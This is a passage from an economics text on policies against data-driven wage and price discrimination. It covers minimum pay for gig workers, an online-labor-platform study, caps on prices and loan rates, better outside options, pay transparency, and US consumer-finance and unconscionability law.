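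A floor also helps workers when the firm has very good data. If the firm knew every worker's reservation wage, its workers would gain nothing. With a floor of 18, it would still hire 180 people, but they would gain 520, the same as under a single wage. The firm would still earn 900, more than it earned when it could only tell the groups apart.

Gig work complicates this because platforms don't pay for waiting. In January 2024 Seattle set minimum pay for each delivery task, based on time and distance. An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, found that base pay per task rose, but tips fell and the most active drivers completed fewer tasks, so their monthly earnings stayed roughly the same. Those drivers also spent more time idle between orders. Drivers wait longer if better pay attracts more of them while higher fees discourage customers.

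New York City's 2019 standard for ride-hailing drivers tries to deal with waiting time. In simplified form, the minimum is

**pay per trip = (rate per mile × miles + rate per minute × minutes) / share of working time with a passenger**

Suppose the part in brackets comes to $6. The minimum is $10 if drivers have a passenger 60 percent of the time, and $12 if that share falls to 50 percent. A platform that recruits too many drivers therefore has to pay more per trip.

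Koustas, Parrott and Reich found that drivers' pay rose under the New York standard, although Parrott and Reich had also written the report on which the city based it. In 2024 Uber and Lyft limited the cost of the standard by locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times, which raised the share of recorded working time that drivers spent with a passenger. Drivers who rely on one app lose the most from a lockout because they have no other source of trips.

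### When workers set the price

The monopsony argument for a floor depends on employers having the power to set pay. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) studies a market where workers have some of that power instead, an online platform where people around the world bid an hourly wage for each remote job. Using about 170,000 job postings from 2008 to 2010, the paper estimates that workers bid about 28 percent above the lowest pay that would cover their costs. Each hour of work produced $4.24 in gains for workers and employers combined, and workers got 46 percent of those gains.

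This is surprising because the site had far more applicants than jobs. But buyers considered only 18 applicants on average and did not see them as interchangeable. A 2023 survey of 113 workers supported the estimate. Those who answered reported pay 24 percent above the least they would have accepted for their last hourly job.

Stanton and Thomas then simulated a 10 percent tax on hiring, similar to a payroll tax on employers:

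| Effect of the tax | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Wage bids that buyers face | +9% |
| Chance that a posted job leads to a hire | −24% to −27% |
| Jobs posted by experienced buyers | −67% |
| Workers' total gain over time | −59% |
| The same, if workers get the tax revenue back | −37% |

Most of the damage from the tax comes from jobs that buyers never post. Buyers who hire once tend to come back, and the tax would prevent many first hires. If the number of postings stayed fixed, returning the tax revenue to workers would leave them 16 percent better off.

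They also simulated a wage floor of $7 an hour, which reduced the gains of both workers and buyers under most assumptions. The gains rose slightly only when the simulation assumed that buyers could switch to other workers and wouldn't post fewer jobs in response to higher bids. In an actual experiment, John Horton imposed a $3 floor on some jobs, and the affected buyers went on to post fewer jobs, which is consistent with the assumption that higher bids reduce postings.

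These results don't contradict the wage example. In that example, a floor raises employment because it stops the employer from holding wages down, which buyers on this platform weren't doing. On Mechanical Turk, where employers post the pay and workers barely respond to it, a floor might work quite differently. The evidence is also old, and the main simulation concerns a tax rather than a floor. Still, it is a reason not to set one floor for all gig work, since the balance of power differs so much between the two kinds of platform.

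### Caps on prices and loan rates

A price cap is the counterpart of a wage floor. The seller charges its captive group $11 and sells it 45 units. With a cap of $8, it would sell that group 60, because restricting sales could no longer raise the price above the cap. The responsive group would still pay $6. A single price for both groups would be about $7.67, which is slightly better for captive customers than the cap but makes the others pay $1.67 more.

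Loans are a harder case. Two borrowers in the earlier example both paid 18 percent, but lending to the first cost the lender 10 percent and lending to the second cost 17. A cap of 15 percent would save the first borrower $300 a year on a $10,000 loan. The second would get no loan, because no lender could cover its costs at that rate.

Cuesta and Sepúlveda measured this trade-off in Chile, which lowered its cap on consumer loan rates by 20 percentage points. In *Price Regulation in Credit Markets*, they found that the rates borrowers paid fell by 9 percent, but the number of loans fell by 19 percent. They estimate that the average borrower lost the equivalent of 3.5 percent of income and that risky borrowers lost more. The cap protected borrowers more where lenders had more market power, but it did more harm than good even in a simulated monopoly.

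Regulators could instead cap the margin above each borrower's expected cost. A limit of 3 points would reduce the first borrower's rate to 13 percent and leave the second's at 18. Cuesta and Sepúlveda found that caps adjusted for risk did less damage but still made borrowers worse off overall. Such caps also give lenders a reason to exaggerate borrowers' risk.

### Better alternatives

The remaining approach improves people's alternatives to accepting the firm's offer. Suppose new employers or better transport raise everyone's reservation wage in group B by 4. The firm's best offer to the group then rises from 16 to 18. Only 60 of them accept, but the other 40 have better alternatives. This approach works however much data the firm has, and nobody needs to inspect its software.

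The same is true of prices. In the earlier medicine example, a household that would have to spend $25 to reach a cheaper pharmacy would pay up to $45 nearby. If a delivery service cut the cost of using the cheaper pharmacy to $5, the household would pay at most $25 nearby.

Some alternatives help more than others. A higher unemployment benefit barely raised wages in Austria, for example. Information can help people who don't know they have good options, such as the German employees who underestimated what other firms paid. An EU directive that member states had to adopt by June 2026 requires employers to tell applicants the starting pay or pay range for a job, and forbids them to ask about previous pay, which is a useful clue to an applicant's outside option.

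Letting workers learn what their colleagues earn can lower wages. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, by Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, studied US state laws that protected workers' right to discuss pay and found that wages fell by about 2 percent. A $1 raise for one of ten workers costs the employer $1 if it stays secret, but $10 if the other nine find out and demand and get the same, so the employer bargains harder with everyone. This kind of transparency works more like an equal-pay rule than a better outside option, and workers with good offers elsewhere have the most to lose.

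Switching also gets easier if people can take their records with them. A driver with five years of good ratings on one app often starts with none on another. The Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to transfer their data, including ratings, but this helps drivers only if the new app counts those ratings.

In lending, portable records would help safe borrowers who overpay because only one lender knows they are safe. Riskier borrowers might prefer that nobody else saw their records.

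### Laws against taking advantage

Older US rules address exploitation more directly. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act forbids "abusive" practices in consumer finance. A practice can be abusive if a company takes unreasonable advantage of "the inability of the consumer to protect the interests of the consumer". That could describe a borrower who has no other lender, or one who can't choose which company collects payments on an existing loan. The definition also covers taking unreasonable advantage of people who don't understand a product's costs.

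The rule has no formula for when an advantage is unreasonable, and the same act denies the CFPB the power to set a general limit on interest rates. The bureau would therefore have difficulty treating a high rate alone as abusive. A case would be stronger if records showed that a lender identified borrowers whom other lenders had refused and raised their rates for that reason.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable. The leading case, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), came from the same Washington credit market that the FTC examined in 1968. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on installment over several years. The store's contract allowed it to repossess everything if she missed a payment on the last item. The federal appeals court said that unconscionability generally involves "an absence of meaningful choice" for one side and terms unreasonably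 favorable to the other. These two elements resemble the first and third steps of the moral argument set out earlier.

To find a contract unconscionable, courts usually want both harsh terms and a defect in how the parties reached the deal, but an extreme price can count heavily. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a New York court ruled for a couple on welfare who had agreed to pay $900, plus credit charges, for a freezer worth about $300. In 2018, California's Supreme Court held that a loan's interest rate could be unconscionable even where no statutory cap applied.

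A court normally compares one contract with what it considers reasonable and intervenes only when the gap is large. An optimizer can earn a great deal from much smaller gaps, such as the one between groups A and B. Few people would sue over a gap that small, even if they knew about it, and many contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court.
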